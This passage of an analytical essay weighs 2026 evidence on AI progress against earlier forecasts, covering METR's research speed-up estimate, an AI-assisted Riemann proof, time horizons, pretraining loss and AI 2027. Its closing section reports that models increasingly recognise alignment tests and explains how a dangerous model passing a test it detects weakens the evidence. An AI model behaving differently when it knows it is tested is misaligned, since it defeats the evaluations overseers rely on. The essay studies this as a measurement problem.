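METR found that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, but this doesn't mean that the takeoff trigger has been met. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would account for 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, or 40%, and even that isn't the share of research work that AI does. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to measure this share in a standard way, but expect competition to make companies reluctant to publish it. They also warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives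 in the late 2020s.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem that dates from 1859. He had found the proof with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

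AI's contribution was clearly substantial. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The panel's question may even have been answered in September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also on the Clay Institute's list.

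A question about who wins the prize would still be open. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

Giving 60% to something that then happens is a reasonable forecast, but the event came surprisingly early. If the panel had spread its 60% evenly over the years to 2040, only about 6% would have been on dates before the end of 2026. Anyone who put much more than 6% on a date that early deserves some credit.

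Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis a warning, because people had named the problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also considers the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI, and the AI-assisted proof is weaker evidence that AI can do what no person can.

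### METR's time horizon

From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the published record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

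Newer models have probably passed the forecast, though the evidence is an extrapolation. Naam compares 80% time horizons projected from a general capability index with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside AI companies. The projections are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-task figure of about 16 minutes, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure of about nine minutes. Nine hours would also exceed the eight hours that the median expert expected AI to reach around 2030 and the median superforecaster expected around 2028.

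Single results on METR's test are very uncertain. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the best-known version of METR's graph requires only 50% success and covers only software.

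Passing a test is also easier than doing useful work. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code changes written by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes.

### Why pretraining loss fell

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses, measured on code from the company's own codebase, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156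 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one, so forecasters need to know whether the new rate will last.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is driving the fall, it should continue or speed up. Both explanations predict the steep fall of 2026, so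 it is weak evidence for either, and the models of 2027 will be much more informative. OpenAI thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as that year.

Anthropic's acceleration also has a rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because the same training methods took longer to produce results there. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR has seen internal data that these critics haven't, so its findings are still good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but the 80% figure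 is much less certain.

Loss also fails to capture much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's falling loss curve on December 4. He notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a government that monitored only loss would have missed the improvement.

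### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors on *AI 2027* moved their dates later during 2025. His own median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and about 2030 by that November. They still forecast an early intelligence explosion, and Naam describes their recent updates as still projecting a singularity fairly soon.

By one measure, even the original scenario may have been too slow. Its research multiplier, which covers only algorithmic progress, reaches 3 in January 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast, counting progress from every source. If half of progress normally comes from algorithms and the other half hasn't sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). The multiplier is about 2.6 if we count only the part of the speedup METR attributes to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz puts METR's result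 several months ahead of the scenario. But METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.6 to 5 in the same calculation, before excluding other causes, so Anthropic could be well behind or well ahead of the scenario.

By another measure, the scenario was much too fast. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of the real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast. A hundredfold error is only about seven doublings, so if task length doubled every four months, reality would be a little over two years behind the scenario. Task length grows more slowly than that in Naam's data from OpenAI, so the delay could be longer.

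Moving a date by two years is a normal response to evidence and doesn't discredit the forecasters. But they would eventually lose credibility if the predicted event always stayed two years away, so it helps to record the reason for each revision and what should happen before the new date if the forecast is right.

### What fast progress is evidence of

The results of 2026 make superintelligence more likely to arrive early, especially for work whose answers a computer can check. The definition also covers work that is hard to check, such as running a company or judging which research is worth doing, where the evidence is weaker. Progress in mathematics could still matter for that work if it carries over to AI research, which involves similar optimisation. Understanding AI considers this carryover possible but unsettled.

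Evidence about capability should change economic forecasts much less. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade a typical economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey to raise her estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress from 14% to 50%, and to put moderate progress at 35% and slow progress at 15%. If she keeps the survey's median growth forecast for each scenario, her overall growth forecast rises only from about 2.5% to 2.9% a year. To raise it further, she would need evidence that she is wrong about how quickly businesses benefit from AI, which a mathematical proof can't provide.

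A forecast of catastrophe depends more on when AI progress happens than on whether it happens. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. A sceptic who now expects this by 2050 should move some of the risk she had assigned to later centuries into this one, unless she has another reason to think AI will be safe. The sceptics had also asked for real-world demonstrations, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 should probably have changed their views more than the Riemann proof did.

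Reassuring evidence is becoming harder to get. METR's *Notes* also describe a study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the setting looked fake. Suppose you think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If the model passes, your estimate falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers your estimate only to about 9.5%.
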